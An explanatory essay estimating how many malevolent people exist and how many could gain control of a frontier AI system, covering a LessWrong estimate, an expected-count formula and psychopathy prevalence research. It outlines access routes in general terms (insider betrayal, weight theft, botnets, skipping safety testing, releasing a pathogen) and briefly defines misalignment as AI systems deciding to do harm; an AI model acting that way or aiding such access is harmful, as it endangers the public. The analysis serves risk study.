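# Who would want to misuse AGI: how many people are malevolent, and which of them could reach frontier AI

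## What is being estimated, and how?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The most likely builders are frontier AI projects, organisations such as OpenAI and Google that train the most capable AI models of their time. Training produces the model weights, a long list of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell only access to the model. Others publish the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter these "open-weight" models.

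Some people would use an AGI to do great harm if they controlled one. This danger is usually called misuse. *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024) summarises the standard distinction between misuse, in which people use AI systems to do bad things, and misalignment, in which AI systems decide to do bad things by themselves. It then proposes dropping the distinction, but a count of dangerous people needs it, because in a case of misuse the system does what its user wants and the danger comes from what the user wants. The two can still mix in practice. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) points out that a malevolent person in charge of an AI project would be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions, which would make misalignment more likely too.

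### Malevolence as a matter of degree

David Althaus returned to the subject in a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. *What is malevolence?* defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue, or to fail to value, the well-being of others. This covers both people who want others to suffer and people who will let others suffer whenever that is convenient. Either group could do enormous damage with an AGI, though only the first would set out to do so.

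Psychologists mostly study malevolence through four related traits, called the dark tetrad. Psychopathy involves callousness, lack of guilt and manipulation, often with impulsive or antisocial behaviour. Narcissism involves an inflated sense of self-importance and a strong need for admiration. Machiavellianism is the calculated exploitation of other people, and sadism is taking pleasure in their pain. People who score high on one trait tend to score high on the others, so researchers also compute a Dark Factor, or D, a statistical measure of what the traits have in common. Althaus and Baumann compare it to the general factor of intelligence.

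These traits come in degrees. Althaus and Baumann note that plenty of people flatter their superiors and enjoy the small mishaps of politicians they dislike, but few would kill former friends to consolidate their power or enjoy watching torture. They reserve the word "malevolent" for those few. *What is malevolence?* uses the word more loosely, for anyone worryingly more likely than others to behave malevolently. Under either definition, counting malevolent people requires a cutoff that is to some extent arbitrary.

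It also matters which traits are measured. Common measures of psychopathy count impulsiveness as well as callousness. Althaus and Baumann think that a callous, manipulative person with good self-control is probably more dangerous than one who is also impulsive, because the impulsive one is more likely to go to prison and less likely to gain power. If they are right, a high score on these measures doesn't necessarily mean a high capacity to cause catastrophe.

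This is one reason to distinguish three easily confused quantities: the number of people with malevolent traits, the number who would do great harm if given an AGI, and the number who would try to get one.

Malevolent traits do not determine what a person would do with AGI. A callous person might want money, status and comfort, which an AGI could supply without a catastrophe, while a person with unremarkable traits might do terrible things out of conviction. A later essay by Althaus, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, considers fanatical actors alongside malevolent ones as people who should be kept away from transformative AI. The two groups overlap, since someone with dark traits can also hold sincere beliefs. *What is malevolence?* cites Stalin, who probably had such traits to a high degree and repeatedly risked death and imprisonment for communism.

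The gap is probably even wider between the number of people who would do harm with an AGI they were given and the number who would try to get one. Being given an AGI takes no effort, while seeking one might take years of preparation and carry a serious risk of prison, for an uncertain benefit. Many of those who do try will have no wish to cause a catastrophe. A thief may want to sell the weights, a spy may be following orders, and an executive may simply be ambitious. An estimate of malevolent misuse should therefore count only people who both intend harm and try to get an AGI, and no survey of personality traits measures that number directly.

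### A first attempt at a number

In their April 2020 essay, Althaus and Baumann argued that people with strong dark traits often rise to power, that Hitler, Stalin and Mao showed how much harm can follow, and that advanced AI could make such a person's rule permanent. On 25 April 2021, a pseudonymous user called keti posted *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety* on LessWrong, a discussion site with a strong interest in AI risk. The post is short and presents its numbers as guesses, but the debate in the comments covered most of what a better estimate would have to include.

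keti began with mass shooters, people who accept a large personal cost in order to cause suffering and who are limited mainly by their means. With an AGI, such a person could do vastly more. As for how they might get one, much AI research is public. Where it is secret, a malicious person could join the organisation and behave decently until the moment came, or could steal what they needed. keti thought that companies might be badly prepared for a thief who was willing to break into buildings and coerce staff, because ordinary cybercriminals avoid such risks. Computing power could come from botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals rent out cheaply. And a malicious actor could gain time on everyone else by leaving out the safety testing.

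The calculation assumes a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it so fast that nobody else can catch up. Given that, keti wrote, a malicious actor takes over the world if three conditions hold:

- at least one malicious actor exists;
- at least one such actor can acquire the code for the AGI;
- at least one who has acquired it can use it to establish a "singleton", a single power that controls the world.

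keti gave each condition a probability of 0.5, on the ground that each seemed quite plausibly true and quite plausibly false. The product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/8.

The earliest objection was that such people may not exist at all. One commenter cited two essays by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* and *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, and argued that people who wanted to cause as much suffering as possible, whatever the consequences for themselves, would already have better options than a mass shooting. Since we don't see anyone taking those options, the commenter saw little reason to worry about such people. According to another reply, which drew on a write-up of a US Department of Justice study, mass shooters almost never have an abstract wish to maximise harm, and typically combine a violent and traumatic background with a short-term crisis and ready access to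 guns. keti acknowledged not having known this but kept the same conclusion, arguing that for nearly all of history no individual could have destroyed the world alone, so the absence of attempts is weak evidence of what people would do once they had the means. keti added that, with eight billion people alive, it would be hard to show that none of them has the motive.

Another commenter started from the opposite end, with everybody on the planet. The commenter assumed that perhaps 1% of people would act malevolently given a real chance at AGI, based on a common estimate of how many people are psychopaths, but thought the vast majority of them have almost no chance of getting near an AGI. "Just to throw a few numbers around wildly", the commenter gave a very rich and very corrupt businessman a 1% chance and a member of the core development team as much as 50%, adding that the answer would depend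 on how secret the project was and how seriously people took the prospect of AGI. The commenter concluded that "maybe a few hundred (??) people in the world" need considering.

It is not entirely clear who those few hundred people are. They may be the malevolent people who also have a meaningful chance of access, in which case requiring access reduces 80 million malevolent people (1% of eight billion) to a few hundred. Or they may be everyone with such a chance, whatever their character, in which case a 1% share of malevolent people would leave only a handful.

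Asked why most people would fail, the same commenter gave the example of an ordinary person with a sadistic streak who knows Elon Musk's personal assistant. This person would have to get a meeting with Musk (1%) and become a trusted ally over the years (0.5%), Musk would have to reach AGI first (2%), and the person would have to use that trust to gain control of the system (5%). Multiplying these probabilities gives odds of one in 20 million. The commenter thought that total dedication might improve the odds to one in 10,000. This seemed far too pessimistic to keti, because people can learn to hack, they may have decades to practise, and an attacker needs only one of the openings that a defender has to guard.

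Two points in keti's replies under *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, though, strengthen the case for a low count. keti doubted that a typical psychopath would do anything especially horrible with an AGI, since psychopaths tend to be selfish rather than malicious, and was more worried about sadists. keti also thought that the vast majority of people who would misuse an AGI would never consider trying to seize one, because of the work and the risk. The commenter who gave the 1% figure accounted for neither point, treating the share of people with a trait as the share who would do harm and not lowering it for those who would be unwilling to try.

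### The formula

These considerations fit into a single calculation. Divide the people who might conceivably gain control of a frontier system into groups according to their position, and for each group multiply four factors:

**number of people × share malevolent × attempt rate × access probability**

Then add up the results. In symbols, with *N* for the number of people in group *g*, *m* for the share malevolent, *a* for the attempt rate and *c* for the access probability, the expected number of malevolent people who gain control is

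E = Σ N_g × m_g × a_g × c_g

An invented example shows how each factor works. None of its figures is an estimate of anything.

An insider is a person whom an organisation has given access to its systems, information or premises. If a frontier AI project has 2,000 insiders, the *number of people* is 2,000. A group should consist of people in roughly the same position. A cleaner and an engineer with a copy of the weights are both insiders, but they belong in different groups if their access differs greatly.

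The *share malevolent* is a base rate, the share of a given population that has a trait before anyone knows anything about the individual. At 1%, 20 of the 2,000 insiders would be malevolent. The estimate needs the base rate for the group itself. A general-population figure works only if malevolent people are just as likely as others to enter the group and stay in it, and Althaus and Baumann suspect that such people are overrepresented among business, military and political leaders.

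The *attempt rate* is the share of these malevolent people who would actually try to gain or misuse control of AGI. If it is 5%, one of the 20 would try. The rate needs a time period, because 5% per year is very different from 5% per career. It also depends on how strictly malevolence is defined. A stricter definition leaves fewer people in the malevolent share, and those who remain are presumably more inclined to act, so it isn't safe to combine a malevolent share based on a loose definition from one source with an attempt rate based on a strict definition from another.

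The last quantity is the *access probability*, the chance that a person who tries will gain enough control of a frontier system to use it for harm. If this probability is 10%, the insiders contribute 0.1 to the total.

Suppose there are also a million outsiders with some skill in computing, that 1% of them are malevolent (10,000 people), that one in a thousand of those would try (10 people), and that each has one chance in 10,000 of succeeding. The expected number of successes among outsiders is then 0.001. Outsiders make up ten of the eleven people who would make an attempt but account for about 1% of the expected successes. The answer to "how many?" is 10,020 if it counts malevolent people in both groups, eleven if it counts those who would make an attempt, and 0.101 if it counts expected successes.

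Counting people with "a realistic route" also requires deciding how small a probability of access can be and still count as realistic. The commenter on LessWrong proposed more than 1%. That threshold excludes all the outsiders in the example and leaves 20 malevolent insiders, one of whom would try.

The total, E, can also yield a probability like keti's. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 − e^(−E), which for E = 0.101 is a little under 10%. This probability is close to E when E is small and approaches 1 as E grows. Independence is a strong assumption here, because conspirators act together and a single leak of model weights would raise the access probability of thousands of people at once.

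keti's three conditions map onto the formula only roughly. The existence of a malicious actor bundles together the number of people, the share malevolent and the attempt rate. Acquiring the code is close to the access probability. The establishment of a singleton lies beyond the formula, which stops at the point where a malevolent person can direct the system to harm and leaves open how much harm would follow.

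### Schemes that sort actors without counting them

Two junior researchers proposed a similar division in October 2023, in an exploratory post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They judged how dangerous an actor is by the actor's preferences, willingness to act on them, and resources. They ranked preferences by how directly they could lead to catastrophe. A wish for human extinction would bring about catastrophe if fulfilled, a wish for a global war would make it much more likely, and an excessive wish to win elections might contribute to it indirectly. They treated willingness as a separate factor because many people hold extreme views but do not intend to act on them. They expected resources, which included talent, money and AI components, to change fastest, for instance if a billionaire decided to finance a small extremist group.

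Preferences correspond to the share malevolent, willingness to the attempt rate, and resources to the access probability. The scheme does not include the number of people, because it was designed to rank actors against each other. It also defines malevolent actors more broadly, including governments and movements that mean no evil but whose aims would raise the risk of catastrophe. Anyone who adopts that definition has to raise the share malevolent accordingly. The two researchers also described an employee who leaks a model because he fears the concentration of power in corporate hands. He would not be counted as malevolent, but his leak could change the access probability for everyone who is.

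*Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe* (Buhler, 2023) had covered access in more detail some months before. Buhler imagined a well-meaning laboratory about to deploy the first AGI, and a person who values punishment, destruction or death for its own sake. This person might hold authorised control, either as a decisive employee or through a political institution with power over the laboratory. They might also take control by attacking from outside, or build a rival AGI with inputs stolen from the laboratory, bought from a criminal who had breached it, or obtained from a public release. Buhler also allowed for a malevolent project that had always been a serious contender and never broke a law. Employees, governments, thieves and wealthy competitors would therefore have different routes to AGI, which is the reason for summing over groups instead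 of applying one access probability to everybody. Buhler attached no numbers to any of the routes.

Others have approached the question through terrorism. The EA Forum's topic page *Risks from malevolent actors* lists a 2022 post by Rose Hadshar on base rates for terrorist attacks and a 2023 post by Vasco Grilo, who asked whether such an attack could cause human extinction and answered "not on priors". But the literature remains thin. In *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence* (2024), Jamie Harris reported not having seen much progress since the 2020 essay. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, writes in its profile *Risks from malevolent actors* that it is unclear how large the problem is compared with others. The share of people who are malevolent has been measured far more than any other factor in the formula, because psychologists were studying psychopathy long before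 anyone connected it with AI.

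## How common is psychopathy, in the population and among people with power?

Guesses at the share of malevolent people often start from the rate of psychopathy, as the LessWrong commenter's guess of 1% did. Published rates for ordinary adults range from well under 1% to more than 4%, and the rate in one sample of business professionals was 21%. Much of this spread comes from how researchers define psychopathy and the cutoff they use, rather than from differences between the people they studied.

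### How researchers measure psychopathy

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) traces the modern concept to Hervey Cleckley, who in the 1940s described people who were superficially charming and seemed normal but were incapable of remorse or love. Cleckley did not regard crime as essential to psychopathy, and thought some of these people might deceive others all their lives without committing an offence.

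The psychologist Robert Hare built on Cleckley's description when he published the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R, in 1991. A rater interviews the person, reads whatever files exist, and scores 20 items as 0, 1 or 2, which gives a total between 0 and 40. Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010), in *Corporate Psychopathy*, sort 18 of the items into four groups:

- four interpersonal items, such as superficial charm and pathological lying;
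- four affective items, such as callousness and lack of remorse;
- five lifestyle items, such as impulsiveness and irresponsibility;
- five antisocial items, such as juvenile delinquency and a varied criminal record.

The remaining two items, on promiscuity and short relationships, count only towards the total.

The usual threshold for psychopathy is 30, which a person reaches if 15 of the 20 items fully apply. Some researchers use 25 to identify a "subclinical" level, and *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* gives 25 as the threshold for psychopathy itself in Europe. The screening version, the PCL:SV, has 12 items and does not require files. Its maximum score is 24, and its thresholds are 18 for psychopathy and 13 for the subclinical level.

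Questionnaires are much cheaper because people rate statements about themselves. Prevalence researchers have most often used the Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale (LSRP) and Hare's Self-Report Psychopathy scale. Another questionnaire, the Psychopathic Personality Inventory-Revised (PPI-R), also covers fearlessness, social influence and resistance to stress. These can be useful qualities, so a calm and confident person can score points on the PPI-R that have little to do with malevolence.

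Thresholds matter because psychopathy seems to vary by degree. In 2007 Guay and colleagues analysed the PCL-R scores of several thousand male prisoners with taxometric methods, which test whether people differ in kind or only in degree. The results favoured a difference of degree. Psychopathy also overlaps heavily with ordinary personality traits such as low agreeableness, and Sanz-García and colleagues conclude that the evidence generally supports a continuum. The cutoff of 30 is therefore a convention, and someone who scores 28 may be almost as dangerous as someone who scores 31.

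### From 4.5% to well under 1%

In June 2021 Sanz-García and colleagues searched three databases for studies that reported a rate of psychopathy among adults outside prisons and clinics. They found 15 studies, covering 16 samples and 11,497 people from North America, Europe and Australia. The rates in individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%. The table gives the pooled rates.

| Group | Pooled rate | 95% confidence interval |
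|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% | 1.6% to 7.9% |
| PCL-R or one of its versions | 1.2% | 0% to 3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9% to 9.5% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6% to 15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5% to 5.9% |
| Community samples | 1.9% | 0% to 5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7% to 10.6% |
| Staff of organisations | 12.9% | 3.2% to 24.7% |

Sanz-García and colleagues estimated that 97.4% of the variation between the samples reflects real differences rather than sampling error, so the average depends heavily on which studies happen to exist. Seven of the 16 samples were made up of students, who had a high rate. A collection with more community samples would probably have produced a lower figure than 4.5%.

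The effects of the factors in the table are also hard to separate. For example, every student sample used questionnaires, so the high rate among students could come from the students or from the questionnaires. When Sanz-García and colleagues analyzed instrument and type of sample together, type of sample still made a significant difference, while the effect of the instrument fell just short of significance. Sixteen samples are too few to settle how much each one matters. The comparison of men and women is based on only six studies.

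Even the 1.2% isn't purely a general-population figure, because one of the studies behind it sampled American managers. In *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) later averaged the three community studies that had used the PCL-R or the PCL:SV with the usual thresholds, and got 0.27%. Those studies covered 1,376 people in total, so the average rests on about four people who met the threshold. One sample included only men without antisocial or borderline personality disorder, which would exclude many of the people most likely to score high.

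Few new prevalence studies seem to have appeared since 2021. The Spanish paper included one of its own, using data from 2002 to 2004. Psychology students had recruited 682 adults, all relatives or friends, to fill in a 240-item personality questionnaire. The researchers translated several leading models of psychopathy into patterns of ordinary personality traits and counted how many people fitted each pattern. To fit a pattern, a person generally had to be at least one standard deviation from the average, in the psychopathic direction, on about three quarters of the relevant traits. Across six definitions, the rate ranged from 0% to 1.0%, with a mean of 0.55%. A looser rule, which required about 60% of the traits, gave a mean of 1.65%. The rates for men and women did not differ significantly, but with so few cases the study could easily have missed a real difference.

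The Spanish researchers attribute many of the high rates reported elsewhere to unvalidated thresholds. If questionnaire scores follow a bell curve and a researcher counts everyone more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average as a psychopath, about 6.7% of the population will qualify, however kind or cruel the population is. The criticism is fair, but a milder form of it applies to the researchers' own method, which requires people to be extreme on three quarters of a list of traits. Few people are, so the method tends to produce a low rate. The researchers acknowledge that future research must establish which procedures are more valid.

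### Who escapes the count

Crime matters more in the PCL-R than in Cleckley's original description, since Hare developed the checklist with prisoners. A callous and manipulative executive who gets full marks on all eight interpersonal and affective items scores 16 points. Full marks on the five lifestyle items and the two items about sex and relationships would bring the total to exactly 30, which is the threshold. A person with no points for antisocial behaviour can therefore reach it only with the maximum score on everything else, including impulsiveness, irresponsibility and a lack of realistic long-term goals.

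Some of the antisocial items, such as poor behavioural control and early behaviour problems, do not require a conviction. But a patient, disciplined person who has stayed out of trouble since childhood would score well below 30, however little he cared about anyone else. Althaus and Baumann consider this kind of person the most dangerous. Raters also depend on information from other sources, which may be scarce outside prison.

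The PCL-R was not built to find callous people who have never been caught or never needed to break the law, so a low rate on it is compatible with a larger number of such people. But the rate does not show how many there are, if any.

Questionnaires don't depend on criminal records, but they can understate or overstate the rate of psychopathy. Few people like to call themselves callous, and skilled manipulators have both the motive and the ability to give more favorable answers. Poor self-knowledge may be a smaller problem than Cleckley believed. Miller, Jones and Lynam (2011) compared people's own reports with those of others who knew them, and the results suggest that people have at least partial insight into their psychopathic traits. Questionnaires can overstate the rate because some, such as the PPI-R, give points for boldness, and because many researchers choose their own thresholds.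 When a trait is rare, even a few careless or joking answers can also raise the measured rate considerably.

The 1.2% and 4.5% figures are not lower and upper bounds on the share of malevolent people. The PCL-R can miss malevolent people, and questionnaires can count people who are merely bold or reckless.

The measured rate of narcissistic personality disorder can change greatly with the diagnostic criteria alone. Under the edition of the American psychiatric manual then in use, a diagnosis required at least five of nine symptoms, such as grandiosity and a need for admiration. In a survey of 43,093 American adults analysed by Trull and colleagues (2010), 6.2% had the disorder if only one of a person's symptoms had to cause social or occupational problems. The rate from the same answers fell to 1.0% if every symptom counted towards the diagnosis had to cause distress or impairment. A meta-analysis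 by Winsper and colleagues (2020) estimated a rate of 1.9%, with an interval from 0.1% to 5.6%, using the stricter 1.0% figure for this survey.

The strict rule makes sense for a clinic, where the purpose is to find people who need help. It works less well for counting dangerous people, because a narcissist who feels no distress and functions well at work may be more likely to gain power.

### Psychopathy among managers

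Paul Babiak, a consultant to seven US companies, was one of the few psychologists who have had the chance to assess executives directly. He and his colleagues studied 203 managers and other professionals whose employers had chosen them for management development programmes. Babiak met each of them, talked to their superiors and subordinates, read their personnel files and scored them on the PCL-R. According to Green Left's *Corporate managers have more psychopathic traits, says study* (2011), nearly 4% reached the threshold for psychopathy, compared with 0.2% of the general population.

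Nearly 4% of 203 people is about eight. Even in a random sample, eight would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 8%. This sample was not random, because the seven companies had agreed to work with Babiak and then selected the participants themselves. The result therefore describes people whom their employers saw as promising rather than managers in general.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the scores. Babiak was the only rater, although he went over some of the scores with Hare. Scores on the different items were very consistent with one another, which may mean that the checklist worked well or that his general impression of a person influenced every item. He left out two items that did not apply, on criminal versatility and the revocation of conditional release, and scaled up the other 18. That made it somewhat easier for a person with no criminal record to get a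 high score, which is arguably an improvement for this purpose but makes the scores harder to compare with those from other samples.

How much more common psychopathy was among these managers also depends on the rate in the general population. If that rate is 0.2%, psychopathy was about 20 times as common among the managers. If it is 1.2%, as in the meta-analysis, psychopathy was only about three times as common. The managers' average score was lower than the general public's. If that is right, the excess came from a few managers with very high scores, not from business attracting or producing people who were more psychopathic across the board.

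The 12.9% rate for staff of organisations is weaker evidence than Babiak's result, though it comes from a meta-analysis. It combines Babiak's managers with 261 purchasing and supply professionals and 204 employees of an advertising agency, both from Australia. Sanz-García and colleagues advise caution because the three samples total only 668 people. Nearly half of the advertising staff were low-level employees, so the figure is not a rate for leaders.

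The 21% at the top of the range comes from the sample of purchasing professionals. The researchers counted anyone who scored at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average on the PPI-R, a threshold that about 6.7% of a normal population would meet. If the scores followed a bell curve, a rate of 21% would put the average purchasing professional about 0.7 standard deviations above the norm. But part of that difference could reflect confidence and calm under pressure, which the PPI-R also measures and which employers might well look for.

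*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) reanalysed 92 datasets to test whether people with more psychopathic traits are more likely to become leaders and whether they lead well. According to Medical News Today, the correlations were weak: people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less likely to be effective ones. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* adds that the link with becoming a leader appeared for some indicators, such as the number of leadership positions a person had held, but not for others, such as whom their peers saw as an informal leader.

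The researchers behind the meta-analysis wrote in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that the average chief executive is unlikely to be a true psychopath. They were still worried, because organisations seemed to be failing to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies. Women were penalised for behaving in stereotypically male ways.

A weak correlation can still matter at the extremes. Suppose, for illustration, that psychopathic traits follow a bell curve and that leaders average a fifth of a standard deviation higher than other people, which psychologists would call a small difference. About 1.7% of leaders would then exceed a threshold that 1% of the population exceeds. With a difference of half a standard deviation, about 3.4% would. The weak correlations that Landay and colleagues found are therefore consistent with a modest excess of psychopaths among leaders,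 but they give no reason to expect 20 times the normal rate.

Surveys of occupations have found similar results. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* (Lilienfeld, Latzman and colleagues, 2014) reports an online survey of 3,388 people in which managers scored higher on psychopathic traits than other workers, and people in dangerous jobs, such as police officers and miners, scored higher than people in safe ones. Most of the associations were small or at best medium. In an online survey of 5,400 people by the psychologist Kevin Dutton, chief executives ranked first among occupations for psychopathic traits, but priests and chefs were also in the top ten. Both surveys relied on online self-reports, and an occupation's average score is weak evidence of how many of its members are extreme.

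The British Psychological Society has described the evidence for more psychopathy in business as "still tentative". That seems right about the size of the difference. The evidence that there is a difference is stronger, since direct assessment, occupational surveys and the meta-analysis of leadership all suggest somewhat higher levels of psychopathy among people in charge.

### Politicians and the wealthy

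The most relevant evidence on politicians comes from Germany, where Maier, Dian and Oschatz (2022) gave candidates for state parliaments a six-item questionnaire on the Dark Factor, the common core of the malevolent traits. The candidates scored about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students in another study, which is a substantial gap on a scale from 1 to 5. Age probably doesn't explain it, because psychopathy tends to decline with age and most candidates are presumably older than most students.

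The comparison still has weaknesses. The candidates and students come from different studies, and their averages are strictly comparable only if both groups answered the same items, because people agree more readily with some items than with others. The candidates also chose whether to answer, and many candidates never win a seat. Most importantly, a higher average does not show how many candidates are dangerous. The whole group might be slightly more cynical than the students, or a minority might be very malevolent.

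Researchers have to rely on expert judgement to assess the personalities of heads of government. Watts and colleagues (2013) examined expert ratings of American presidents and found that the presidents were higher in grandiose narcissism than the general population. Presidents rated higher on this trait also tended to rank higher for perceived greatness. But there have been only a few dozen presidents, and the experts knew how each presidency had turned out. Democratic politicians may also be a poor guide to dictators, whose route to power is often more violent.

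There is even less direct evidence about the wealthy. None of the 16 samples in the meta-analysis consisted of rich people. Babiak had the salaries of the managers he studied but did not report them, and even a well-paid vice president has far less money than a billionaire who could finance a frontier AI project. Psychologists have found that people high in Machiavellianism care more about wealth and fame than others do, but that does not show that they are better at acquiring either. We can currently only guess whether malevolence is more common among the very rich than among managers.

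### Do malevolent people rise?

With so little direct evidence, estimates have to rest largely on reasoning about how people come to power. Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent people to be overrepresented among the powerful. Machiavellianism and narcissism often involve an obsession with power and fame, so people with these traits try harder to rise, and the traits may also help them succeed. The same argument applies to AGI, because most people have no ambition to control such a system. Malevolent people could therefore make up a much larger share of those who try than of the population.

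The claim about ambition has some support. Houston (2019) found that all four dark tetrad traits, especially narcissism and psychopathy, were associated with a stronger desire for power. O'Reilly and Pfeffer (2021) found that narcissists were more willing than others to engage in office politics and rated themselves as better at it. But Leckelt and colleagues (2019), who followed 1,526 people in Germany, found only a weak link between narcissism and having a job that involved supervising others.

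The claim that the traits help people succeed is more doubtful. In its favour, *In Search of the Psychopathic Leader* (Palmen, 2021) describes a theory that some features of psychopathy resemble what companies look for in talented leaders. For example, grandiosity can be mistaken for vision, and a lack of feeling can be mistaken for toughness. Babiak's managers fit the theory quite well. The higher they scored on the PCL-R, the better their companies rated their communication, creativity and strategic thinking.

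Psychopathic traits can also hold people back. Among the same managers, those with higher scores received worse ratings as team players, as managers and for their overall accomplishments. In a survey of British households, Coid and colleagues (2009) found that psychopathy was associated with imprisonment, homelessness and admission to psychiatric hospitals. Someone who acts on impulse and alienates colleagues will often lose a career before reaching an important position. High levels of narcissism may also be a disadvantage. *Narcissistic Leaders* cites a meta-analysis in which people rated moderately narcissistic leaders as more effective than those with very low or very high levels.

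However, the British Psychological Society notes that the high scorers in Babiak's sample tended to hold more senior positions. Their companies apparently gave more weight to how they presented themselves than to how they did the job, or had promoted them before the problems became clear. There were too few high scorers to generalise from safely, but in at least some of these companies, poor performance does not seem to have been the barrier to promotion that the reassuring argument relies on.

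Both sides could be right about different parts of psychopathy. *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work?* tests the idea that boldness is mostly useful at work while meanness and disinhibition are mostly harmful. If so, high psychopathy scores among leaders may largely reflect boldness, the component least connected to malevolence, and an estimate based on total scores would overstate the danger. People who combine meanness with self-control are still a worry, and there don't seem to be good figures on how common they are.

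The dictators whom Althaus and Baumann cite show that malevolent people can rise to rule a country, but they don't show how many similar people failed to. Althaus and Baumann also concede that observers may notice malevolent traits more readily in leaders who caused great harm than in leaders who did good.

Selection into power also creates a risk of double counting. If an estimate uses a high malevolent share for executives because malevolent people compete harder to become executives, it already includes that ambition. The attempt rate for malevolent executives can still be high, but it must be based only on what they would do from their present position.

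### People who work on AI

No published study appears to have measured psychopathy, narcissism or the Dark Factor among the staff and leaders of frontier AI projects, the groups that matter most for AGI. Results from other groups offer only rough guidance. Dutton's lists of the ten occupations highest in psychopathic traits and the ten lowest include neither engineers nor programmers. Hassall and colleagues (2015) found that business students scored higher than psychology students on all four components of psychopathy they measured, but that result is more relevant to future executives than to researchers who train models.

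Psychopathy may be more common among people who work in AI because most of them are men. The meta-analysis put the rate at 7.9% for men and 2.9% for women. Those rates would imply 6.9% for a workforce that was 80% male and 5.4% for one with equal numbers of men and women. The choice of instrument changes the estimate by more than that, and the Spanish study found no difference between the sexes.

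In the imaginary frontier project with 2,000 insiders, that choice determines whether we would expect about five psychopaths (at the 0.27% found in the community studies), 24 (at the PCL-R rate of 1.2%) or 90 (at the pooled rate of 4.5%). Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these rates holds inside an AI company. A staff survey would be a start, but if employees thought their jobs depended on their answers, those with the strongest psychopathic traits would have the most reason to lie.

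## How many people say they want others to suffer or society to collapse?

Psychopathy may be the wrong trait to count. As keti argued on LessWrong, a typical psychopath is selfish rather than malicious, and someone who wants money and status has no obvious reason to wreck the world that supplies them. Work by the psychologist James Blair (2005) gives this argument some support. He distinguishes reactive aggression, which is triggered by fear or frustration, from instrumental aggression, which is planned to gain a reward, and he regards the instrumental kind as especially characteristic of psychopathy. A person who hurts others only to get something should lose interest in hurting them once an AGI can get it more easily.

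But callous people can also act on other people's hatreds. Reinhard Heydrich, who chaired the conference that planned the murder of Europe's Jews, had shown little interest in politics as a young man. After the navy dismissed him, he joined the SS at the urging of his fiancée, a committed Nazi. He came to believe in the cause, but ambition and indifference to other people seem to have come first. A rate of psychopathy is therefore better evidence of how many people would tolerate a catastrophe than of how many would want one.

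### Six motives and what each would want from AGI

Selfish domination is the motive closest to ordinary psychopathy. A person who wants to rule would use an AGI to become rich, safe and impossible to remove. This could cause enormous suffering as a side effect, since a ruler with an AGI might stay in power indefinitely and have little need of his subjects' goodwill. Others can at least bargain with such a person. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, most malevolent people have fairly self-centred and opportunistic preferences, and would probably be easier to buy off than fanatics.

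Sadists enjoy causing or watching suffering, so they would want victims. In eight studies with more than 2,000 participants, Chester, DeWall and Enjaian (2019) found that sadistic people took more pleasure in aggression, and that this pleasure depended on believing the target had suffered. That suggests an AGI couldn't satisfy them with convincing fake victims, at least if they knew no one was suffering. Nobody seems to have tested whether sadists also value suffering they will never see. This matters a great deal for the scale of the danger, because an AGI could create far more victims than one person could watch.

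Spite is a willingness to accept harm to oneself in order to harm someone else. A spiteful person might use an AGI to ruin a rival, a former employer or a country, and the threat of retaliation would deter him less than it would deter a selfish person. Revenge differs from spite in that the avenger believes the victim has done wrong. This can limit the harm, because most people want to punish only a few serious wrongdoers, but an avenger who blames an entire nation or religion has no such limit.

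*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines ideological fanatics as people who are completely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and are ready to use any means. They would want an AGI to make their beliefs permanent and to convert, subdue or punish everyone else. Many fanatics would die for their cause, so personal danger deters them less than it deters most malevolent people. They may also want to harm more people. A sadist could be content with a few captives, but a fanatic who believes that all unbelievers deserve torment would want much of humanity to suffer.

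Other people want humanity to end, out of despair, hatred of the species or principle. Radical negative utilitarians, for example, think preventing suffering matters so much that some might welcome a painless end to all life. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that there are almost certainly fewer than 1,000 of them worldwide, and notes that prominent negative utilitarians such as Brian Tomasik emphasise cooperation and compromise. A person who wanted extinction would use an AGI mainly to make a weapon.

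This last motive requires much less control of the system than the others. A would-be ruler has to keep control of an AGI for years and prevent everyone else from taking it back. Someone who wants everybody dead, and doesn't mind dying too, might need it only long enough to design and release a pathogen. A few such people could therefore matter more than many would-be rulers with the same access.

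People often have several of these motives at once. A sadist may find an ideology in which his victims deserve to suffer, and a humiliated man may want both revenge and power. Adding up separate estimates for each motive would count such people more than once.

### Sadism, spite and revenge in surveys

The largest public collection of answers on the Dark Factor comes from Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler (2024), who study how dark traits relate to political preferences. More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries rated the 16 statements in the D16 questionnaire from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table paraphrases four of them and gives the unweighted shares.

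| What the answer implies | Mild answer | Strong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to make some people suffer, even at the price of going to hell with them | 10.3% | 6.4% | 16.7% |
| Would take a punch so that a disliked person received two | 13.4% | 7.7% | 21.1% |
| Would not be very uncomfortable about hurting people | 8.2% | 3.6% | 11.8% |
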